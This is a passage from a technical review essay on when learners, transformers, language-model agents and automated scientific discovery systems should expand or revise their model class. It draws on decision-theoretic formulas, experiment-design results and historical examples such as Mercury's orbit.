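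The formula also shows why a fixed threshold works badly. Expanding at a belief of one half, the level below which the people in Collins and Koechlin's model start a new strategy, is right only when the price is 0.225 nats per remaining prediction. If the total price is 4 nats, that happens with about 18 predictions left. A learner that always uses this threshold waits too long with 40 left and expands too readily with 10 left.

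In the environment, expanding the model family can be right even when the current family lacks nothing. When the penalty for expanding was only 0.0125 nats per remaining prediction, the best policy expanded in 98 per cent of noise episodes, usually in the first round. It expanded in 7 per cent when the penalty was 0.1, and in none when it was 0.4. Li and colleagues therefore count an expansion as a mistake only if another action had a higher expected value at the time, regardless of the true cause.

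The one-step formula simplifies the problem by treating $\Delta$ and $\delta$ as constants, although both change as the learner sees more data, and by comparing expansion only with doing nothing.

### Repairing one position or changing the rule

A patch and an interval explain the same observed anomalies about equally well. They differ at positions where the interval predicts a label that no patch covers. Let $n$ be the number of such positions, and let $g$ be the average loss per round that each of them causes to a learner who only patches. Once the learner is confident that there is an interval, expansion beats a patch when

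$$n\,g\,H > c_E - c_p$$

where $c_E$ is the price of expansion and $c_p$ the price of a patch. With two uncovered positions, a loss of 0.08 at each and 20 predictions left, expansion gains 3.2 nats, so it pays up to a price of 3.7 if a patch costs 0.5. The exact solution for two anomalous positions puts the limit slightly higher, at about 4.5. For five anomalous positions it is about 11.7.

The learner usually believes in an interval well before adopting one is worthwhile. Once the odd label at a single anomalous position at the top of the range has recurred, a matching interval is about four times as probable as a matching exception. Each further anomalous position lengthens the exception list and multiplies those odds by about 16. After two or three positions, more anomalies hardly affect the belief, and they affect the decision only if they show that the interval leaves out more positions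 than the learner thought.

Li and colleagues checked this by keeping two anomalous positions and moving them apart, with unseen positions in between. When the two were adjacent, expansion was worth at most 0.14 nats more per remaining prediction than a patch. When they were at the ends of a stretch of five positions, the figure was 0.68. Two anomalies can therefore make expansion worth much more if they imply that the rule fails over a wide range.

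Replacing a list of cases with a shorter rule involves a similar choice, but people usually make it by considering only past cases. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) studied a learner that reads an integer sequence one term at a time. It stores the terms until a recurrence (a formula that computes each term from earlier ones) takes fewer bits to write down than the terms themselves. For the Fibonacci numbers, the rule takes 22 bits, and the learner adopts it after seven terms.

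This learner disfavours complicated rules, but it can still adopt a short rule that is wrong. In a sequence that repeats 0101010, the first six terms alternate, so a rule with period 2 fits them. The next two terms are both 0, which breaks the rule, and the learner cannot identify the true period of 7 until it has seen 17 terms. Among 20,000 sequences from a public encyclopedia, about 90 per cent of those that fitted some recurrence at first fitted none in the class by the end. A short rule that fits past data may therefore not hold for long enough to justify the complexity it adds. Ganeshan's learner penalises a rule's length but has no horizon, so it cannot weigh that length against how long the rule will be useful.

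### What waiting is worth

Waiting can be better than either expanding or staying, even when the one-step formula favours expansion. Suppose 20 predictions remain, the prices are the same as before, and the learner's belief that it needs the richer class is 50 per cent. The required belief is 45 per cent, and expanding now is worth 0.5 nats more than never expanding. Now suppose the next label will show whether the learner needs the richer class. If it does, which happens half the time, the learner expands with 19 predictions left and gains 5.5 nats. Otherwise it keeps its current class and gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 2.75 nats on average, 2.25 more than expanding at once.

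If the next label cannot resolve any uncertainty, waiting only delays the benefit. Expanding one round later is then worth 0.275, which is 0.225 less than expanding now.

In a simplified version of the environment, the learner makes one decision after a fixed history. It can also pay 0.1 nats to see the label of a position announced in advance before it decides. If $v_a(Y)$ is the value of action $a$ once the learner has seen label $Y$, the information is worth

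$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a v_a(Y)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[v_a(Y)\big]$$

This is zero if the same action would be best whatever the label turned out to be.

Li and colleagues follow one history of 16 observations. A threshold at 4 fits all of them except two labels at position 15. Position 16 is unseen. It should have label 0 if an interval ends at 14, or label 1 if position 15 is an exception. The probability of an interval is 71 per cent and that of an exception is 21 per cent.

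With position 16 announced, 30 predictions left and expansion priced at 4, the expected scores are −15.6 for staying, −13.3 for expanding, −12.9 for patching and −12.5 for waiting. Waiting is best, by 0.33 nats. With position 2 announced instead, waiting has no value and the learner should expand at once. (The choice between patching and expanding changes too, presumably because every predictor sees the announced label free of charge before scoring begins, and a label at 16 supplies part of what expansion would have added.)

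The best action also depends on the price and the horizon. With position 16 announced, raising the price from 0.5 to 16 changes the best action from expanding to waiting and then to patching. Raising the number of predictions from 5 to 40 changes it from patching to waiting. The 16 observations are identical in every case, so a rule based only on the history must get some of these decisions wrong.

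Sometimes waiting for more data cannot help. An interval that ends at 15 and a threshold with an exception at position 16 both differ from a plain threshold only at position 16, so no data can tell the two laws apart. In such episodes the best policy usually patches position 16 and expands only 22 per cent of the time.

### Early and late revision in full episodes

For full episodes, Li and colleagues compared other policies with a reference policy that is given the rules of the environment but not the cause of the episode. The reference policy looks two steps ahead and estimates what follows. They could compute the true optimum for a shorter version with 12 rounds, and there this kind of lookahead came within 0.015 nats per episode of the optimum.

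They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to choose the actions. Each transformer received the observations, the announced position, the prices and the remaining rounds. The exact predictors supplied the predictions, so any loss came from the transformer's decisions.

The table gives losses relative to the reference in nats per episode, so negative numbers are gains. The counting rule counts only positions with single or repeated anomalies and never considers an interval. The evidence trigger expands the family when structural evidence passes a threshold. Like an e-detector, it limits false alarms but does not account for prices or horizons. The first three columns of figures are for the standard prices and 40 rounds, and the last is an average over 120 combinations of prices and episode lengths.

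| Policy | Noise episodes with expansion | Loss per noise episode | Loss per interval episode | Average loss, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained on score alone | 11% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Counting rule | 12% | 0.05 | 1.48 | 0.24 |
| Evidence trigger, retuned for each setting | 10% | −0.12 | 1.62 | 0.42 |
| Evidence trigger, fixed | 10% | −0.12 | 1.62 | 1.19 |
| Surprise trigger, fixed | 62% | 2.04 | 1.80 | 2.31 |
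| Never expand | 0% | −0.58 | 9.81 | 1.29 |

A learner that never expands saves about half a nat when there is only noise and loses almost 10 nats when there is an interval. The surprise trigger makes the opposite mistake and expands in most noise episodes. Averaged over all settings, it does worse than never expanding, and the fixed evidence trigger does only slightly better. Most of the fixed evidence trigger's loss comes from settings where the penalty for expanding is large relative to the time left, because it still expands there.

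The small transformers lost between 0.04 and 0.09 nats on average, depending on the training method. The one in the table learned from scores, without access to the reference's choices, and came closer to the reference than any trigger did. Giving a transformer the exact probabilities of the causes did not improve its decisions, so it was already extracting enough evidence from the history.

The transformers learned the other actions less well. The transformer trained on score alone patched without expanding in only 9 per cent of exception episodes, compared with 41 per cent for the reference. In histories where the reference always waited for an informative label, the transformers became only 10 to 22 percentage points more likely to hold back. They also responded too weakly to prices outside their training range, which suggests that they had learned the price rule only for that range.

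A learner can also be slow to adopt a missing structure because it assigns that structure a low prior probability. Li and colleagues took transformers trained only to predict labels and trained them further on data without any intervals. The transformers' implied prior probability of an interval fell from 25 per cent to about one in 25 million. When intervals reappeared, the transformers started predicting them seven rounds later than a Bayesian learner with the original prior, but no later than one with the new prior. Brief training on the original data restored the earlier behaviour. Researchers should therefore check a slow learner's prior for the alternative before concluding that it requires too much evidence.

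### When every alternative is free

If expansion carries no penalty, the learner should always use the richer predictor and average over every possible law, so it never has to decide whether to expand. An animal that infers hidden causes, as in accounts of fear extinction, is in this position because it can always posit a new cause as part of ordinary inference.

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers in such a setting. Each sequence had 30 examples from a linear regression whose weights switched once, at an unknown point, which is a parameter shift. The best strategy resembles the Bayesian change-point averaging used on the Nile data, with a separate regression for each possible switch point.

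The researchers trained the transformers on sequences with a switch after the 10th to the 20th example and tested them on 5,000 sequences with a switch after the 12th. On the first example after the switch, a transformer that was not told when the switch occurred had an error almost ten times the usual level. It recovered over the next several examples, and its errors closely tracked those of the Bayesian average. A transformer told about the switch one step late recovered immediately, so the first transformer recovered more slowly mostly because it had to detect the change.

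The uninformed transformer also predicted worse before the switch, because it gave some probability to a change that had not happened yet, which left less for the correct possibility. This is a small example of the loss $\delta$.

When the new weights were nearly the opposite of the old ones, a transformer given the date of the switch used examples from the old regime to help predict the new one. This is better than discarding the old examples, but the transformer must have learned how the regimes are related. Dudley and colleagues also proved that suitable transformers exist for a single switch between linear regressions, but did not prove that training is guaranteed to find them. In a test on disease records from Thailand, giving an existing forecasting model the date of an upcoming policy change cut its error by about 25 per cent for forecasts made shortly before the change.

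These results show that a transformer can combine alternatives that appeared in its training, but not whether it can determine when an alternative is worth a separate penalty. Li and colleagues tested the latter.

### Language models that notice but do not act

Li and colleagues also tested 13 language models on the single decision. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from successive training stages of OLMo 3, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. The prompt described the game and the actions, and listed the observations, the prices, the rounds left and the announced position. They measured the probability the model gave each action at the point where it had to name its decision.

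The models' decisions barely depended on the observations. In the four versions of OLMo 3 Instruct, the probability of expanding differed by at most one percentage point between the four causes. Marking the failures in the prompt did not change this. A full description of the four causes and their frequencies made most models more likely to expand, but the increase was no larger when there was an interval. In Qwen 3 8B, the probability of expanding on noise histories rose from 1.5 to 71 per cent.

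To see whether the models' predictions had changed, the researchers kept the same prompt but asked for the label at a given position instead of a decision. At 53 to 65 per cent of the points where the reference would expand, the predictions had moved towards the labels of the interval. Ten of the 13 models never chose to expand at such a point. The other three expanded often, but not because their predictions had moved.

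A learner that considers intervals changes its predictions sharply at the interval's upper end and leaves its predictions well below that point unchanged. The language models changed their predictions on both sides of that point, with no clear step. This looks more like retuning a threshold, or copying the labels of nearby positions, than class revision. It is not evidence that the models recognised an interval and then failed to use it.

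### Stating the gain, and time to reason

In another version of the prompt, the researchers stated the expected gain per round from expanding, so the model only had to compare it with the price. A gain of 0.21 nats per round adds up to 6.3 over 30 rounds and 2.1 over 10, so at a price of 4, expanding beats doing nothing only in the longer game. All 13 models became more likely to expand when the stated gain was larger, but the price and the number of rounds left had almost no effect on 11 of them. The other two expanded nearly every time.

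Reasoning before answering corrected this. Qwen 3 8B reasoned until it finished, and two OLMo 3 Think models reasoned for up to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text). All three then weighed the stated gain against the price and the horizon in roughly the right proportions. About 1,000 tokens of reasoning were enough for Qwen.

Reasoning helped much less when the models had only the history. Qwen typically wrote about 14,000 tokens, then gave expansion an average probability of 8 per cent on interval histories and 3.5 per cent on matching threshold histories. The reference expanded in 53 per cent of the interval histories and 2 per cent of the threshold histories. On interval histories, raising the price from 1 to 16 lowered Qwen's probability only from 10 to 5 per cent, while the share in which the reference expanded fell from 93 to 3 per cent. The words "interval" and "block" appeared in fewer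 than 1 per cent of Qwen's reasoning texts, which mostly described a single boundary with exceptions.

This last result rests on one model. The OLMo models did not finish reasoning about the history within their limit, and their forced answers followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. When answering without reasoning, models with 32 billion parameters made better use of a stated gain, but their decisions still hardly reflected the history. The study included no frontier models, so its results may not hold for them. Frontier systems can learn unfamiliar rules by interaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent on new games, depending on the software that managed its memory. However, those games do not isolate the decision to revise a model class.

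For models like the ones tested, an engineer could calculate the gain separately and put it in the prompt. Simple statistics may often be enough for this, since the counting rule came within 0.24 nats of the reference without using intervals. But its designers had simulated 200,000 episodes at each length to estimate what expansion was worth after each pattern of failures. In the environment, the richer class also contains the true law, and the learner knows the price and the horizon. Outside the environment, someone whose model fails has to estimate all of these, perhaps before anyone has written down the richer class.

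## Experiments designed to expose a missing mechanism

Nineteenth-century astronomers had a model that failed before anyone had proposed a better class. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose long axis slowly turns, and it turns slightly faster than Newton's law of gravity predicts. Urbain Le Verrier, who discovered the excess, attributed it to an unknown planet inside Mercury's orbit. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall, in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*, put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), following new calculations by Simon Newcomb, and tried changing the law instead. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance. ThatsMaths' *Mercury’s Mercurial Orbit* (2022) reports that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.000000157 would produce the extra turning with little effect on the other planets.

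Changing the exponent is retuning within the class of power laws, and one exponent has to fit every orbit. If the exponent is $2 + \delta$, a nearly circular orbit turns by about $180\,\delta$ degrees per revolution. With Hall's value, Mercury's orbit turns by 0.10 arcseconds per revolution, or about 42 over the 415 revolutions it makes in a century. The Moon makes 1,337 revolutions in that time, so its orbit should turn by an extra 136 arcseconds. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion precisely enough to rule out that much extra turning, so no single power law fitted both orbits. General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, accounts for Mercury's 43 arcseconds and adds only about 2 to the turning of the Moon's orbit.

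Astronomers could only compare the orbits they had, but an experimenter can choose what to measure and so needs a way to find measurements that would expose such a conflict.

### More information about the wrong model

Researchers often choose the experiment they expect to provide the most information about the model's parameters. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that choosing experiments this way can hide a missing mechanism indefinitely.

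Their proof uses two experiments, both with normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. According to the current class, the first has an unknown average result $\theta$, and the second has an average of exactly zero. The class is right about the first experiment, but the second really has an average of $\Delta$. Let $v_n$ be the experimenter's remaining uncertainty about $\theta$, expressed as a variance, after $n$ runs of the first experiment. The information about $\theta$ expected from one more run is

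$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{v_n}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The expected information from the first experiment is always positive. Within the class, the outcome of the second experiment does not depend on $\theta$, so its expected information is zero. An experimenter who always chooses the experiment with the most expected information will therefore repeat the first one forever and never observe $\Delta$.

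Suppose the initial variance is $\sigma^2$ and $\Delta$ is $2\sigma$. The first run provides 0.35 nats of information and the 101st only 0.005. By then the experimenter has a very precise estimate of $\theta$ but no evidence about whether the class is adequate. A single run of the other experiment would give a rival model with the correct value of $\Delta$ an average advantage of 2 nats in log score.

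Comparing several candidate models does not help if they all omit the same mechanism. They make the same prediction for the second experiment, so an experimenter who picks experiments where predictions differ will skip it too. *OPINE-World* (2026), which studies agents that explore unfamiliar games, likewise argues that exploration has to test the representation as well as reduce uncertainty about parameters.

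The proof covers an experimenter who plans one step ahead with a class that is certain about the second experiment. Choosing a few experiments at random would eventually reveal $\Delta$, and Ma and colleagues reserve some weight for such exploration. But random choice may take too long when there are many possible experiments and the budget is small.

### One parameter for both experiments

In the proof, the second experiment would reveal the error on its own. Ma and colleagues also give an example in which neither experiment alone reveals it. The simplest model class of this kind predicts the same average $\theta$ for both experiments, while the true averages differ by $\Delta$. The class can fit the data from either experiment perfectly, because $\theta$ can be set to match that experiment's average.

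If a share $w$ of the runs goes to the first experiment and the rest to the second, the best single $\theta$ is the weighted average of the two true values. The class then loses, on average per run,

$$J(w) = \frac{w(1-w)\,\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

nats of log score. For $\Delta = 2\sigma$ this is $2w(1-w)$, the formula in the paper. It is zero if all the runs go to one experiment and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with an even split.

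The number of runs needed to reject the class is roughly the logarithm of the test's threshold divided by $J$. For a threshold of 40, that is about 7 runs if they are split evenly and about 20 if nine in ten go to the same experiment. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, rejection took 12 to 28 per cent more experiments than this kind of estimate implies.

### Choosing an edit and an experiment together

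An experimenter with hundreds of options needs some idea of what the model might be missing. Ma and colleagues' program therefore considers pairs, each made up of an edit to the model and an experiment that would test whether the edit is necessary. Each edit adds or changes one mechanism, and up to three compatible edits can be combined. The library of edits includes interactions between variables, responses that level off (saturation), outside forces, delayed effects, hidden variables and changes in how the instruments relate to the system.

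For each pair, the program calculates how closely the current class could imitate the edited model:

$$\hat J(m, w) = \min_{\theta} \sum_{e} w(e)\; D\big(q_m(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid e)\big)$$

Here $q_m$ is the prediction of the model with edit $m$, $p_\theta$ is that of the current class, $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $w(e)$ is the share of runs given to experiment $e$. The minimum is outside the sum, so a single value of $\theta$ must fit all the experiments. A high score means that retuning could not remove the difference if the edit were right. The program also accounts for the edit's complexity and the cost of the experiment.

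Saturation shows why the edit matters for choosing the experiment. Suppose the true response to an input $x$ is $10x/(10+x)$, the current class is straight lines through the origin, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. For inputs between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 0.93 and is never off by more than 0.022, less than the noise. At an input of 2.6, the same line predicts 2.42 but the true response is 2.06, a difference of 12 standard deviations. A saturation edit fitted to the early data predicts that the response will level off at larger inputs, which gives the experimenter a reason to measure there. In a saturation task that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, the program likewise chose an input 2.6 times the limit of the original data.

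In each round, the program compares 16 edits, each paired with 32 possible experiments, but runs only one experiment. It learned which pairs to prefer by training on 2,000 simulated systems whose missing mechanisms were known.

### Rejecting the class before revising it

A high score shows only what would happen if a proposed edit were right. The program makes no revision until the class-level evidence ratio, calculated from forecasts fixed before each result, passes a threshold.

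The program tests each revised class separately, so it divides a total false-alarm risk of 5 per cent among the tests. The first class gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the third 0.42, which correspond to thresholds of 40, 120 and 240. Later shares keep shrinking in the same way, so the total never exceeds 5 per cent. The program can fit a revised class to all the old data, but evidence against that class starts again from 1 and comes only from later experiments. Otherwise the results that suggested the new class would also count as a test of it.

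The test rejected the first class in 2.1 per cent of simulations where that class was adequate, just below the permitted 2.5 per cent. It rejected 93.9 per cent of classes that lacked a recoverable mechanism, after a median of 7.8 experiments. When the missing mechanism had only a weak effect, it rejected 80.5 per cent, after a median of 15.6 experiments.

Rejection does not guarantee that any available edit is right. If none gains enough support from later data, the program reports that its library is insufficient.

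### Results on simulated systems

Ma and colleagues tested the program on 400 simulated systems not used in its training, allowing up to 32 experiments on each. The table gives the percentage of missing mechanisms the program recovered exactly, the percentage of adequate classes it revised needlessly, and the average number of experiments it ran.

| Method | Exact recovery | Needless revision | Experiments |
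|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and experiment chosen together | 89.5 | 1.9 | 18.7 |
| Same test, edit and experiment chosen separately | 79.5 | 2.2 | 21.6 |
| Parameters refitted for each experiment in the score | 70.5 | 2.0 | 24.7 |
| Revision when residuals are large | 62.0 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

The second row shows the best competing method, and the 95 per cent interval for its difference from the first row is 6.5 to 13.75 points. Choosing separately recovered 87.5 per cent with 64 experiments, less than the joint method recovered with half as many. The joint method's advantage was larger with very few experiments; with eight, it recovered 56 per cent and separate choice recovered 43 per cent.

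Without the shared-parameter requirement (third row), the score allows a different $\theta$ for each experiment, so it misses conflicts like the one between Mercury and the Moon, and recovery falls by 19 points.

The paper reports the same results for revision on large residuals twice, once as a separate competing method and once as a modified version of the joint method, so it is unclear how much of the 27.5-point difference comes from the trigger alone.

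Starting with a large class did not solve the problem either. A method that searched an expanded library from the beginning fitted 422 candidate models per system, compared with 46 for the joint method, and recovered 77 per cent of the mechanisms.

Some mechanisms cannot be recovered exactly because another formula predicts the same results in every available experiment. When two such formulas existed, the program found the original one in 52 per cent of cases, but its answer included a valid equivalent in 96 per cent.

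### When the library lacks the answer

In another 200 systems, the true mechanism was outside the library. These mechanisms included hysteresis, where a system's response depends on the path it took to its present state, and sudden switches between laws. The program reported an insufficient library in 88 per cent of cases and supported a wrong model in 5.5 per cent, compared with 70 and 14 per cent for the method that chose edits and experiments separately.

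A robot with low confidence in its list of features can also detect that something is missing, but the low confidence may come from a clumsy push. Here the experimenter can repeat and vary the conditions, which makes the evidence against the model class much stronger. The program still can't invent the missing mechanism. When Ma and colleagues withheld one type of edit from training but left it in the library, recovery was 79.2 per cent, so the program can use an edit it was never trained on if somebody has added it to the library.

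### Tests on other people's equations

The researchers also tested both methods on two public collections of differential equations. The joint method recovered 69.8 per cent of the 63 systems in ODEBench and 73.3 per cent of the 60 in ODEBase, compared with 57.1 and 60 per cent for separate choice. In each collection, the joint method solved nine systems that separate choice missed and missed one that separate choice solved. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

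It succeeded in 42 of 55 attempts on DiscoverPhysics, a set of 11 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, while the comparison method succeeded in 34. Five of the eight extra successes came from a single world, but prediction error fell in all 11.

These results come from a preprint, and all the experiments were simulations that a computer could easily repeat. Ma and colleagues generated the main test problems from a library they wrote themselves. The public collections are a fairer test, but the program still needed a library that could express their equations. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system cannot be sure the library meets that requirement, and may be unable to run the experiment that would expose the problem.

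The test also makes no allowance for small errors. Ma and colleagues aim for the simplest class whose error is below a chosen limit, but with enough data the test can reject a class whose error is already below that limit. Their training penalises complexity and experimental cost, but the rejection threshold doesn't depend on how long the model will be used. In the Structural Revision Environment, that length of use determined whether revision was worthwhile.

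### Asking a language model for new mechanisms

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) replaces the fixed library with a language model. The system keeps a pool of candidate models, fits their parameters numerically and weights them by how well they explain the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. If the best candidate predicts a new result badly or fits the existing data poorly, the system prompts the language model for new candidates, usually including the current ones and their errors in the prompt. It then fits and weights the new candidates in the same way as the old ones.

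In a chemistry benchmark, the system had to find how the rate of a reaction depends on seven quantities, including temperature, acidity and the concentrations of several substances. It started with three measurements and chose 22 more. With the same number of measurements, it predicted the rate under new conditions more accurately than the alternatives, including LLM-AutoSciLab, which combines a language model with an automatic search for formulas. In one run, a poor fit led the system to request new models after 6 and 15 measurements, and one from the second request sharply reduced the error.

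Two reactions show how the results varied after 15 measurements. For one, the system found the true law, with three unnecessary factors attached, and had an error of 0.033, compared with 0.750 for LLM-AutoSciLab. For another, the true law was a power of the concentration, but the system chose a curve that levels off. Its error was 0.115, and LLM-AutoSciLab's was 0.018. (The benchmark counts an error below 0.05 as a success.)

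Murphy's system chooses experiments on which its current models disagree, so it can have the blind spot that Ma and colleagues describe. New proposals reduce this risk by creating more disagreements, but the system requests them only after a result has gone wrong. Its check also has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. Both papers report better results than LLM-AutoSciLab, but on different tasks, so these results do not show which of the two approaches is better.

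Another of Murphy's tests used simulated neurons whose ion channels open and close at random. For one neuron, models that included this randomness had a normalised error of 0.38, compared with 7.41 for models that treated the neuron as deterministic. So a system that can propose new mechanisms may still fail if it has the wrong model of noise.

### Rules that an agent has to test

Software agents that use language models face a similar problem when their expectations about an environment are wrong. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives such an agent a separate list of rules and leaves the language model unchanged. Each rule states what effect an action has under a certain condition. The list starts empty. An unexpected result can suggest a rule, but that result alone is never enough for the agent to use the rule in predictions or plans. Enough independent observations must support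 the rule first.

If a later observation contradicts a rule, the agent first narrows the rule to the conditions that the remaining evidence supports. It suspends the rule if that evidence is too weak, and retires it if repeated contradictions leave no support.

One test used a small simulated building where the agent had to unlock a door and lift a box in the next room. Only a blue key worked for the first 20 episodes, and then, without warning, only a green one. The agent could lift the box only with the door shut and its hands empty. The change of key is a parameter shift, because the rule keeps its form and only the colour changes. The requirement that the door be shut is structure that the language model did not predict. The agent spent many of the early episodes on experiments. It succeeded in 62 per cent of episodes before the change of key and 95 per cent after it. An otherwise identical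 agent without learned rules never succeeded.

Without experiments, the crucial rules never gained enough independent support, and the agent did no better than one without rules. But experiments also take up actions that the agent could use for its task. For this reason, *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) measures the accuracy of an agent's world model separately from its success at the task. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agent runs an experiment only when the answer could change its next decision.

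It also found numerical laws. In a simulated laboratory, it had to work out how a property of a crystal determined the correct setting for a reactor. Before using a law, it had to predict the result for a crystal it had not tried. It completed 10 of 12 standard problems and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the three comparison methods completed none. All the environments were text-based. Wang and colleagues note that random effects would require statistical tests instead of counts of supporting observations.

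The same approach can help an agent recover from its own mistakes. In *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails at a computing task keeps a list of possible explanations. Before trying a repair, it runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of its workspace, and it does not act on an explanation that the result contradicts. It keeps this evidence even after undoing a failed repair. On 113 tasks, this method raised the average score by 5.1 percentage points.

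### Using a simulation to confirm a first guess

An agent can have a good way to test its ideas and use it badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process images and text simulate an action before taking it. In the games and robot tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Even so, six of the nine models had lower average success with the simulator than without it. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly every task and fell from 35 to 27 per cent. GPT-5 used it in 21 per cent of tasks and gained one percentage point.

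For questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator that followed the model's written instructions. The models typically formed one hypothesis and simulated it. The generator could produce a plausible picture even of a wrong hypothesis, which made the model more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several hypotheses and choosing the one that best matches what the agent has observed. They did not test this remedy, and their study included no Claude or Gemini models.

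A list of hypotheses helps only if it includes the right one or the learner can generate it. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence*, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 100 children aged 7 to 10 had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys. An adult had told them to match the colours, which worked for only one box. The true rule was to match the number on the key to the number of shapes on the box. The locks were unreliable, so a failed attempt did not prove that a key was wrong, and children often tried the same key again.

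Two-thirds of the children opened every box, but only 15 per cent then applied the true rule to new boxes. Unlike the children, computer models that chose from a fixed list containing the true rule always found it. The model that matched the children best could also invent its own pairings of keys and boxes, and it allowed for unreliable locks. It often opened all five boxes with a separate pairing for each, which completed the task but gave no prediction for a sixth box.
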